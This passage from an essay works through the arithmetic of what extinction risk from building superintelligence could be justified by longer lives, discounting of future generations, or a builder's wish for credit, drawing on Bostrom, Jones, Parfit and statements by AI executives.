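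The same formula applies to much smaller benefits. If AI added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, which is above the top of Amodei's range. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years now, the break-even risk would be 67 percent.

### How many extra years a risk requires

The same calculation can be used to find the life expectancy needed to justify a given risk. At a risk of p, life expectancy after success has to be at least 40/(1 − p) years. A 10 percent risk requires 44.4 years, a gain of 4.4, and a 25 percent risk requires 53.3 years, a gain of 13.3. Adding 13 years is an ambitious target for medicine, but far less than immortality.

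The extra years of life needed to offset the risk depend on how long a person has left. At a 25 percent risk, the gain must be a third of their remaining years, so someone with 10 years left needs 3.3 more and someone with 60 left needs 20. Bostrom points out that the interests of different groups therefore conflict. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them cannot wait for a safer launch, while young, comfortable people can.

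All of this assumes that a 60-year future is worth exactly one and a half times as much as a 40-year one. Bostrom doubts that people value their years this way. He imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you immediately. If every year counted equally, the flip would be fair, and a small bonus for winning should make anyone accept it. Bostrom thinks few people would, even for an extra $10,000 or an extra year of life.

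To allow for this, Bostrom makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length raised to the power 1 − γ. Here γ has the same form as the curvature of consumption, but it applies to years of life and is much smaller. He takes 0.26 as a typical estimate from health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 93 percent.

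He also considers pure time preference, which means caring less about a year only because it comes later. His middle setting is 3 percent a year. It makes far more difference than the curvature does, as the gains needed by someone with 40 years left show (the calculations use Bostrom's formulas and assume that life gets longer but no better):

| How the person values years | Extra years needed at 10% risk | Extra years needed at 25% risk |
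|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Time preference of 3% | 11 | 49 |
| Both | 16 | 97 |

With both adjustments, the break-even risk for lives of 1,400 years falls to 35 percent. In most of his own runs with these settings, Bostrom also assumes that life becomes twice as good, which would raise the break-even risk to 61 percent. An impatient person can still accept a 25 percent risk for the sake of a longer life, but only if the extension is very large or life also gets better.

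A curvature (γ) of 0.26 is probably too low to explain why people refuse the coin flip, because someone with that curvature should accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for a doubled lifespan. Someone who would risk no more than 10 percent for it has a curvature of about 0.85. Without time preference, even that person breaks even at a 42 percent risk of death when the prize is 1,400 years. The value of a lifespan has no ceiling for any γ below 1, so a long enough life outweighs almost any reluctance to gamble. Someone who rejects the gamble at every length must believe that extra years stop mattering at some point, or care about something other than years.

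### Who gives this reason

Amodei has a personal reason to want faster medical progress. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness. Within four years, a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95 percent of cases of the disease, which had previously killed half its patients, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Amodei had been studying theoretical physics and moved to biology. He came to think that its problems were too complex for human researchers to solve alone, and that AI was the only technology that could give them the help they needed. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, told the outlet that his father's death had shaped the course of his life. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that it taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems".

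He told the story to explain why he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow AI down. The story is good evidence that he cares about how slow progress harms patients, but it doesn't show what risk of catastrophe he would accept to speed that progress up.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, and double the human lifespan to about 150. He noted that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century and that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. People who reached 150 might live to see further advances that let them live as long as they wanted. At Davos in January 2025, he called a doubling within five to ten years "not at all crazy" if "we really get this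 AI stuff right", as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

If that doubling gave the average person 75 more years on top of the expected 40, the break-even risk would be 65 percent with all years counted equally. It would be 23 percent with Bostrom's middle settings for curvature and time preference and no improvement in the quality of life. So even under a forecast as bold as Amodei's, accepting the top of his own risk range is justified only for someone who is fairly patient or who also expects life to get better.

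Other executives have shown similar hopes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Sam Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten healthy years to human life. Ten more years would justify a 20 percent risk if all years counted equally. But investing in a longevity company carries no risk of extinction, so Altman's investment doesn't show how much risk he would accept for the same result. Musk, by contrast, said in a March 2022 interview that people should not try to live for a very long time, because society would stagnate if the old never died. Judging by his own words, this value doesn't explain his choice.

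Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes the most direct argument from longer lives to faster AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says that AI's benefits to billions of living people, above all faster medical progress and greater prosperity, largely justify speeding it up. He says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point would not, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

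Counting lives supports both judgments. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year and 620 million in a decade, somewhat fewer than Barnett's figure. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten points would therefore lose 62 million lives and save an expected 800 million, while a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point would lose 620 million and save an expected 80 million. These totals assume that AI would have prevented every death during the delay, which favors the case for speed.

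Barnett, however, thinks the probability that AI directly causes human extinction is very low, and that delay would hardly reduce it, so he is not an example of someone who accepts a 25 percent risk. In his view, technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. His values would permit a substantial risk in return for long lives, but he favours speed mainly because of his forecast.

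### Would success bring long lives?

An AI that does what its makers want might still fail to cure ageing. Amodei wrote that there is "certainly no guarantee" that lifespans without a fixed limit are biologically possible. He also expects some experiments to stay slow however intelligent the researcher is, because cells and animals can only grow so fast. Research on ageing can be especially slow, since a trial that waits for people to grow old takes decades.

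The objection has little force if all years count equally. Suppose that a successful launch has some chance of leading to lives of 1,400 years and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40. At a 25 percent risk of extinction, a 1 percent chance of the long lives is enough to break even. This should worry anyone who relies on the model, because a small chance of living for a millennium could then justify a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. With Bostrom's curvature and time preference, the break-even chance rises to 62 percent, and the argument depends heavily on whether medicine can defeat ageing.

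Ordinary medicine will keep lengthening lives even without superintelligence. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year for decades. In Bostrom's formula, such progress lowers m₀. If it ever brought m₀ down to m₁, the prospect of longer life would not justify any risk, and only a better quality of life could justify one. Bostrom accepts that an independent breakthrough against ageing could considerably postpone the best launch date, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

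Barnett doubts that narrower medical AI could reverse ageing. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that medical research alone would not have created. He expects that reversing ageing will likewise require general-purpose AI agents, and he thinks the abilities that make those agents useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, there may be no safe way to reach very long lives quickly. His example is less persuasive about modest gains, though. Medicine has added decades to life expectancy without general-purpose AI, and 13 more years would be enough to offset a 25 percent risk if all years count equally.

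Anyone who holds this value has a strong reason to fund research on ageing that carries no risk of extinction. Even a small chance of success would be worth a great deal to someone willing to risk everyone's life for an extra 13 years. An AI developer who wanted those years for everybody but took no interest in other ways of getting them would be inconsistent.

### When a life is long enough

Some people think that about seventy good years make a full life. Bostrom compares life on this view to a cup. Dying before the cup is full is a misfortune, but pouring in more adds little. Longer lives would then be worth much less. An average person of 33 has 37 years to go until seventy and might expect to live through 33 of them without AI. Securing all 37 would justify a risk of about 11 percent. To justify a 25 percent risk, life would also have to become roughly a fifth better.

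The view also changes whose interests matter most. People over seventy have already had their share of life and would neither gain nor lose much from a launch, while the young could lose most of theirs. Bostrom agrees that anyone who holds this view should want to wait significantly longer.

He rejects it because he thinks it confuses age with the problems that usually come with age. Extra years look unattractive when they bring illness, pain and loneliness, but successful AI would probably restore health and youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. When researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they were even less willing to trade time for health.

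The study is good evidence against setting the limit at seventy, since the participants were well past that age, were ill, and still wanted to keep nearly all the time they had. They were valuing only a single year, so their answers are little evidence about the value of a fifth century, but this hardly matters for a 25 percent risk. If further years stopped adding value at 100 instead of seventy, our 33-year-old could gain 27 years over the usual 40, which would justify a 40 percent risk if all those years counted equally. A limit on the value of long lives easily rules out the 97 percent figure, but it has to be close to today's lifespans to rule out 25 percent.

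### Children and the survival of the world

People want things besides more years for themselves. A grandmother with five years left might gain from an immediate launch and still prefer to wait, because her grandchildren could lose decades of life. Bostrom replies that young people also love parents and grandparents who may not live through a delay. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel when added up over everybody.

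That reply covers only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he cares about, and that most people's wishes go well beyond their own future well-being. He suspects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice.

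Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, and people who find the question absurd have not said that their break-even risk is zero. A builder can also be coherent without sharing the average person's values. His main point still stands, because even a modest wish for humanity to continue can change the answer. Suppose a person with 40 years left values the world's survival after their death as much as some number of extra years of life, and successful AI would not add to that value. If AI offers 20 more years, a 25 percent risk stops being worthwhile once they value the world's survival at more than 20 years of life. Many parents would give up that much for their children alone.

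The more extra life AI offers, the more a person must value the world's survival for that concern to rule out the gamble. If AI offers 75 extra years, the world's survival has to be worth more than 185 years of life to them. If it offers a life of 1,400 years, the threshold is about 4,000. A builder with modest hopes for medicine can therefore accept the risk only if they care very little about what happens after their death, whereas one who expects to live for a millennium can care a good deal and still accept it.

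### What the 97 percent figure means

Bostrom argues from his go/no-go model that, on his assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97 percent. He does not claim that a risk that high is acceptable. He adds later models with curvature and time preference because the first leaves so much out, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström is unimpressed by these qualifications and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the case for existing people first and leaving future generations for later. The complaint is partly fair, because Bostrom also compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and readers will remember that comparison more easily than the qualifications.

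In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could, more generally, stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. The model therefore leaves out any difference between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 percent of people. In the second case, about 7.8 billion people would die so that 240 million could live for 1,400 years. This is an improvement under the model because the average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the present 40.

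The same problem arises with the executives' figures. Someone who values only expected years of life and would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for 14 extra years should also accept the certain death of two billion people to give the other six billion those years. A builder can refuse, perhaps because killing some people to benefit others seems worse than exposing everyone to the same danger. But the builder is then relying on a value other than years of life, and has to consider what else that value rules out.

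Most people would also consider a 25 percent chance of extinction worse than the death of a quarter of humanity, because the survivors could rebuild and have children. The planner in Jones's models treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and taking that into account could lower the break-even risks in his models.

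## Giving little weight to future generations

Killing everyone differs from killing most people mainly because it also prevents future generations from existing. Giving those generations little weight raises the break-even risk, but "little weight" can mean several things that lead to different decisions about when to build.

### Three kinds of low concern

Pure time preference means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. It applies to everyone's welfare, including that of the people building AI. Someone with this preference cares less about their own life at eighty than at fifty, and less about people in 2200 than people in 2100.

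On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The birth of a happy child whose existence depends on our choice therefore adds no value. The timing of an effect doesn't matter, so a living person's thousandth year counts in full.

Plain indifference is harsher. It means not caring about anyone who is not yet born, including people who are certain to be.

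Derek Parfit's philosophy paper *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a case that separates these attitudes. A technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later, leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people, all of whom would have been born whether or not he had checked. Their deaths count fully on the person-affecting view, but not at all to someone who is simply indifferent to future people. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, a thousand deaths in two centuries' time matter less than three deaths today.

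| Attitude | Later years of people now alive | People who will be born whatever we choose | People whose existence depends on our choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | Count for less | Count for less | Count for less |
| Person-affecting view | Count in full | Count in full | Don't count |
| Plain indifference | Count in full | Don't count | Don't count |

When the danger is extinction, the person-affecting view and plain indifference to future generations have much the same implications, because extinction prevents future people from existing. Pure time preference, however, can reduce the risk worth accepting. In Bostrom's basic model, where the alternative is never building superintelligence, a time preference of 3 percent lowers the break-even risk from 97 percent to 44 percent. It also makes waiting more attractive, because most of the extra centuries of life are far in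 the future and count for little, while death at launch would be immediate.

Bostrom notes that this effect reverses if AI would also make life much better, since an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement. Impatience is therefore a reason to hurry only if the builder is hoping mainly for a better life soon rather than a longer one.

### Why safety outweighs speed on the impersonal view

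On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrated this by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

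With today's population, a war that killed everyone would cause about 80 million more deaths than one that killed 99 percent of people. If only existing people count, that is a small addition to the 7.9 billion who would die in either war. Parfit was concerned with the future that extinction would prevent. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Parfit wrote that if this whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

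Parfit added that people can agree with him without caring about the sum of happiness. Some people care most about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in later centuries. A builder who wants AI for the sake of knowledge therefore has a strong reason to fear extinction, even if they don't care how happy people are in the year 3000.

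*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If the average star could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by those stars could run simulated human minds, the loss would be around 10²⁹ lives a second.

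Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any realistic delay would last years or decades. Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion equally valuable years. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, so that reduction is worth a delay of ten million years. The number of stars doesn't affect this result, because a richer future makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion.

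By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Arguments about the size of the prize therefore make little impression on people who take the impersonal view, because a larger prize makes it more important to secure it at all, and getting it a decade late hardly matters.

Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting of the future, but it would fail at a constant rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, everything more than a century away makes up only 5 percent of the future's value, and a ten-year delay could reduce the value of the prize by as much as a quarter. The example of the technician's victims illustrates why few moral philosophers would accept such a rate.

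### Building now or in ten years

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 25 percent risk of extinction and that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 10 percent. Suppose also that life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, as in Bostrom's model, and that every year of life counts equally.

If the builder goes ahead now, people alive today can expect 0.75 × 1,400, or 1,050, more years each. If the builder waits, about 22 percent of them die of ordinary causes during the ten years. People live an average of 8.9 of those years. The 78 percent still alive at the launch have a 90 percent chance of surviving it and gaining 1,400 more years. That adds 981 years to the average, for a total of about 990.

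Waiting therefore lowers each living person's life expectancy by about 60 years, but it raises humanity's chance of survival from 75 to 90 percent. A builder who holds the person-affecting view should go ahead, and one who holds the impersonal view should wait. If waiting would bring the risk down to 10 percent, building now is better on the person-affecting view as long as its risk is below 29 percent, while on the impersonal view the limit is barely above 10 percent. Most of the executives' 10 to 25 percent range falls between those two limits.

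The person-affecting builder still has to take shorter delays seriously. If the same reduction in risk took less than about seven and a half years, waiting would be better for people now alive as well. That works out at roughly two percentage points of risk for each year of delay. The limit changes with the builder's impatience and with how good life after AI would be:

| Pure time preference | Longest worthwhile delay if life gets longer only | If life also becomes twice as good |
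|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| 3% a year | 10.5 years | 5.0 years |

An impatient builder who hopes only for longer lives should therefore accept the ten-year wait, but only by a small margin. On the impersonal view, if a billion good years lie ahead, the same reduction in risk would justify waiting more than 160 million years.

A builder may also be able to launch before the decade ends. If the risk fell at a steady rate from 25 percent to 10 percent over the decade, the best time to launch for people now alive would be after about two years, when the risk had fallen to 21 percent. Compared with launching immediately, this would add a small amount to each person's life expectancy, six or seven years. In this example, someone who cared nothing for future generations would still be mistaken to launch at 25 percent.

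A builder who expects humanity to last for a very long time can justify rejecting the full ten-year wait by discounting future people only if their weight is practically zero. The wait would lose eight billion people sixty years of life each, or 480 billion years in total, but it would raise the chance that later generations will exist by 15 percentage points. If those generations count in full, the wait is worthwhile as long as they would live at least 3.2 trillion years between them, which is 400 years of history at today's population. If they count at 4 percent, humanity would have to last another 10,000 years. If humanity lasts Parfit's billion years, any weight above about one part in 2.5 million is enough to justify the wait.

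These results assume that waiting makes AI safer and that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Bostrom stresses that humanity faces other dangers without superintelligence. If those had about a 1.8 percent chance each year of ending humanity, they would cancel the benefit of waiting ten years, even on the impersonal view. He also fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. His definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become, so such a ban might count as a catastrophe. In the example, a one-in-six chance of a permanent ban would also cancel the benefit of waiting. Someone who cares a great deal about the distant future can therefore have a reason to hurry, but that reason depends on these forecasts, not on the value of getting AI's benefits a few years sooner.

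### Jones's results on discounting

In the simplest model from Jones, a planner chooses how long to run AI, and the weight on future generations does not affect that choice. Every generation has a higher income if AI is safe and disappears if it is not, so giving future generations more weight increases the gains and losses together.

In his single-gamble model the weight matters a great deal. Let D be the planner's total yearly discount rate, counting impatience and deaths but subtracting births. For a singularity that brings infinite consumption and leaves mortality unchanged, the break-even risk is

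p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/D),

where v is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption, and g is the growth rate without AI. With γ at 2, v at 6 and g at 2 percent, the first fraction is one seventh. At Jones's usual discount rate of 2 percent the second fraction is one half, and p* is 7.1 percent. Lowering D to 0.55 percent reduces p* to 3.1 percent, and as D approaches zero so does p*.

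Ordinary growth would eventually make later generations very rich without AI. When γ is above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling, and people living a few centuries from now would already be close to it. The singularity mainly helps the generations before then, whereas every generation would lose everything in an extinction. A planner who discounts the future less gives more weight to those later losses.

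If AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the break-even risk instead of lowering it, which is why Jones's figure with γ at 2 rose from 30 percent to 91 percent. With the lower discounting, the planner's total discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, because fewer people die each year. An endless series of years is worth 1/0.0055, or 182 years at full value, without AI and 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years, with it. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 182/2,000, or 91 percent. Lower mortality, unlike infinite wealth, gives every later generation something it would not otherwise have had.

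Faster population growth accounts for part of the gain in Jones's model, but he shows that the general result does not depend on it. If the same number of people were born every year and AI doubled their lifespan, a planner who did not discount the future would still accept a 50 percent risk.

Caring about future generations therefore does not guarantee caution when the only alternative to building AI now is never building it. But few people would expect medicine never to advance without AI, and Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. In the ten-year example, a planner with the discount rates behind the 91 percent figure would wait. Building now would be worth 1,500 years at full value and waiting about 1,700, because nearly all later generations would get their longer lives either way.

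In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to the death of 10 percent of people partly because births are a fixed share of the population. Killing a tenth of people therefore makes every later generation a tenth smaller. But real populations can recover, and at the recent growth rate of just under 1 percent a year, the world would make up a 10 percent loss in little more than a decade. Losing a tenth of humanity also would not destroy a tenth of its science and art, whereas extinction would end both.

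Caring little about future generations is also a weak reason to neglect safety. In his later paper on safety spending, Jones notes that the United States in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP, through lost economic activity, on Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. A 25 percent risk is more than 80 times as large. A 10 percent risk justifies spending 15 percent of income on safety even if later generations are left out, and about 26 percent if people value those generations as much as their own remaining lives.

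### People who would not otherwise exist

The person-affecting view is less plausible for people born later than for people already alive, because almost any large decision changes who will be born. A new technology changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way.

Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, which makes life better for a while and much worse later. The people who live in the poorer future would never have been born if the country had conserved its resources, so as long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He thought there must be a moral objection to such a policy, but not the usual one that it harms people. He suggested concealing the problem from officials who decide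 on nuclear energy, because they would be more likely to decide well if they wrongly believed that a risky policy was against its future victims' interests. In a later talk, Parfit argued that greatly lowering the quality of future lives is just as bad when it is worse for nobody in particular. He called this the No-Difference View and admitted that not everyone had accepted it.

The same problem arises for any AI catastrophe that leaves survivors. Imagine that AI causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so that people in 2200 lead short, poor lives that are just worth living. Nearly all of them would owe their existence to the events that AI set off, so on the person-affecting view, the builder has done them no wrong. Bostrom made this point in a 2003 footnote, writing that there would typically be no future people whose well-being our present actions affect, except for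 embryos and fetuses that already exist. In practice, a builder with the person-affecting view has almost as little reason to consider later generations as one who is indifferent to them. This matters for Amodei's estimate because it includes disasters that people would survive.

The view also excludes benefits to future people. If AI cures a disease that would have killed millions in 2150, it does not make those millions better off, because without AI other people would have been born instead. A builder who ignores future generations when counting the harm of extinction cannot cite their health and wealth as a reason for taking the risk.

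A builder can coherently hold the person-affecting view and accept these implications. Another option is a mixed view, on which how well future people live matters but how many of them there are does not. The mixed view avoids Parfit's objection to the policy that uses up resources. It gives a builder more reason to prevent a lasting collapse, but the only reason it gives to prevent extinction is still that people now alive would die.

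### A last generation

A different case, in which nobody is killed, tests whether the absence of future people is bad in itself. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A pill would give everyone now alive the best life they could have but make them all infertile. In Roberts's illustration, existing people have a well-being of 10 if they all take the pill. If many of them refuse, existing people have 8 and the people born later have 10. On the person-affecting view, everyone should take the pill, even if the gain were much smaller.

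The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse. Since the pill benefits everyone who exists, he argues, the objection must concern the people who would never exist, and they must matter for their own sakes. In support, he points out that nearly everyone agrees it is wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, which means that the interests of a child who does not yet exist can give us reasons. By the same reasoning, he argues, the happiness that another child would have should give us a reason to create it.

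Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter morally and that a happy life would benefit the person who got to live it. But she holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's loss therefore counts against the outcome in which the child is born, while a happy child's loss from never being born does not count, because the child doesn't exist in the outcome where it misses out. On her account, people need not have children, but they should treat any children they have well.

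This fits how most people think about families, since few would say that a couple with two children does wrong by not having a happy third. It also shows that a builder can be neutral about creating future people without treating their interests as worthless. Roberts offers her principle as a credible alternative that McMahan has not ruled out. Many people will still find the pill horrifying. A builder who would refuse it because humanity would end values something beyond the welfare of people now alive.

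McMahan's side also has an awkward implication. Roberts observes that if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, it may be right to keep humanity going even when that makes life much worse for a great many people. Bostrom's trade of ten million years of delay for one percentage point of safety is an extreme example. Someone could reasonably reject that trade without concluding that future people count for nothing.

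The pill is also a gentler way to end humanity than anything in the executives' forecasts, because nobody dies early and everyone alive benefits. A builder who would happily take it has explained why humanity ending does not trouble them, but they still have to justify a 25 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive now.

### What parents want

An AI builder who holds a person-affecting view can count future generations indirectly, through the wishes of people who are alive. On this view, living children count in their own right, while unborn grandchildren count only through their grandparents' hopes for them. Similarly, a dying person's wish for a library to survive can count even though the library has no interests.

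In the ten-year example, waiting shortens the average person's life expectancy by 60 years and makes humanity's survival 15 percentage points more likely. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values the survival of the world after them at more than 400 extra years of their own life. The threshold was about 4,000 years when the alternative was never building AI. A moderate wish for humanity to continue may therefore be strong enough to justify delaying AI by a decade but too weak to justify never building it.

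Four hundred years is still a lot to give up, and many people might choose the longer life if they trusted AI to deliver it.

### Where the builders' own words clash with it

Few people defend a large risk by saying that future generations don't matter. Among founders of AI companies, Barnett comes closest. He argues for developing AI quickly largely because of the benefits to people alive today, but he thinks extinction is very unlikely. The executives who give the 10 to 25 percent figures, or run the largest laboratories, tend to speak enthusiastically about humanity's long future.

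Musk has said for years that he wants to make life multiplanetary so that civilisation can outlast a disaster on Earth. In August 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future* and called it "a close match for my philosophy". In the book, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that protecting future generations is a moral priority. Hassabis told Wired in June 2025 that, if all went well, people would travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy. Amodei took the title of *The Adolescence of Technology* from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Comparing humanity's present stage to adolescence makes sense only if humanity has most of its life ahead of it.

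Although these remarks don't show how any of the three would weigh a future person against a living one, they make low concern for the future an unconvincing explanation of their choices, especially Musk's. A city on Mars would take generations to become self-sufficient and would do little for most people now alive, so the person-affecting view gives hardly any reason to build one. Someone who spends a fortune on it to help civilisation survive, and also accepts a 20 percent risk of ending civilisation, needs some other reason for accepting that risk.

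One possible reason to accept the risk is that humanity might never reach other stars without advanced AI. That could justify a large risk if the only alternative were to give up the technology forever, but it does not justify taking the risk this decade, because people could still reach other stars if they set out ten years later.

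## Personal legacy and the wish to be there

A ten-year delay might deprive today's builders of the chance to be the people who made advanced AI possible, and some may mind that a great deal. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as "idiosyncratic reasons" for wanting AI sooner, and notes that participants in a successful launch might get an outsized share of the profits and glory. He doesn't model these motives, but they are worth modelling because they can justify a large risk even for someone who expects AI to do nothing for the rest of the world.

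### Credit, control, discovery and witnessing

A builder may want credit, meaning that other people know what they did and admire them for it. They may want control over the finished technology or the pleasure of solving the problem, or they may just want to be alive when the technology is built.

| What the builder wants | Does it survive human extinction? | Must the builder be the one who succeeds? |
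|---|---|---|
| Credit | No, because nobody is left to give it | Yes |
| Control | No | Yes |
| The pleasure of solving the problem | Yes, because it comes before the catastrophe | Yes |
| Witnessing the event | Yes, if only briefly | No |

People can want credit that they will never experience. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that "it is not only our experiences that we value" (quoted in Cholbi 2015). In *The Afterlife* (2012), he imagines that you will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects most people would be dismayed and see less point in much of what they do. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare includes projects that may not succeed until the distant future among those most at risk of losing their point. Seeking lasting fame is such a project, so a builder who wants it has a selfish reason to fear extinction.

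Survivors of an AI disaster would also blame the people who had hoped for credit. Someone who cared only about their reputation would therefore rather kill everyone than half of humanity, because nobody would be left to condemn them. Few people would admit to that preference, and it is a good reason to doubt that anyone cares only about reputation.

### What authorship is worth

Suppose a builder values ordinary survival without advanced AI at 1, catastrophe at 0, and success with AI they build themselves at 1.4. Their break-even risk of catastrophe is then 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent, which is above the top of Amodei's range. If they value the same success at only 1 when somebody else achieves it, their willingness to gamble comes entirely from wanting to be the one who builds the AI, because another person's AI would bring the same cures and wealth.

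*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that includes a measure of this attitude, called "enmity". A company's enmity is how bad it would find a rival's victory compared with disaster, so an enmity of 0.4 means that losing to a rival is 40 percent as bad. The builder in the example has an enmity of 0.29, the same as their break-even risk. The two are always equal when the alternative is a rival who is certain to succeed safely. If the rival's attempt carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the builder would still prefer to do the job themselves at any risk up to 32 percent, more than six times the rival's.

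A builder who is already famous has more to lose from extinction than an unknown engineer, and so is more cautious. If their existing reputation adds 0.3 to the value of every outcome except extinction, success is worth 1.7 and the alternative 1.3, and the break-even risk falls to just under 24 percent.

The pleasure of discovery justifies more risk than equally valued credit, because the builder enjoys it even if everyone then dies. If discovery is worth 0.4 and ordinary survival is worth 1, building yields 0.4 for certain, plus 1 with probability 1 − p. That beats ordinary survival whenever p is below 0.4, so the break-even risk is 40 percent, compared with 29 percent for credit. Consider someone who has 40 years left, counts every year equally and cares about nobody else. To accept a 25 percent risk, they would have to value the discovery as much as 10 more years of life, or value credit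 as much as 13 more years. If the discovery mattered to them as much as all 40 years, they should build at any risk short of certainty. The same arithmetic applies to witnessing, as long as the catastrophe is slow enough for the builder to see what they wanted to witness.

Wanting to be the one who succeeds is also a reason to hurry. Suppose again that waiting ten years would lower the risk from 25 percent to 10 percent, and ignore the people who would die in the meantime. Someone who values success at 1.4, no matter who achieves it, should wait. A builder who values only their own success at 1.4 should not wait if they think there is more than a 58 percent chance that someone else will finish first.

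### Two buttons

Suppose two buttons would start the same AI, with the same risk and benefits. Only the builder can press the private button, while anybody can press the public one. A person who cares only about humanity's gain would accept the same maximum risk for both, so if they would press the private button at a 25 percent risk, they should be just as happy for a stranger to press the public one. The builder in the example would press the private button at any risk below 29 percent, but has no reason to want a stranger to press the public one, however low the risk.

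Real motives are probably mixed. Suppose success is worth 1.2 to a builder if someone else achieves it and 1.4 if they achieve it themselves. The highest risk they would accept is then 17 percent when a stranger builds the AI and 29 percent when they build it. At a risk of 25 percent, this builder would go ahead and would also want the government to stop everyone else. A person who wants only to witness the event needs it to happen in their lifetime but doesn't mind who builds the AI.

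If a stranger is certain to press the public button within the hour, everyone faces the same risk whatever the builder does. A builder who cares even slightly about authorship then gains by pressing first, however high the risk. In a race, vanity can therefore affect what happens without outweighing eight billion lives, because the risk to those lives is the same either way.

### Achilles' choice

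People have long understood this kind of preference. In Book 9 of Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles says that his mother, the goddess Thetis, has told him of two possible fates. He can stay to fight at Troy, where he will die but win fame that lasts forever, or he can go home, live a long life and be forgotten. Even readers who think fame is the wrong choice can easily see why it tempts him.

Homer presents the choice as difficult. Achilles describes it while threatening to sail home, and he returns to battle mainly to avenge his friend Patroclus. In the *Odyssey*, his ghost says he would rather be a poor man's hired labourer than king of all the dead.

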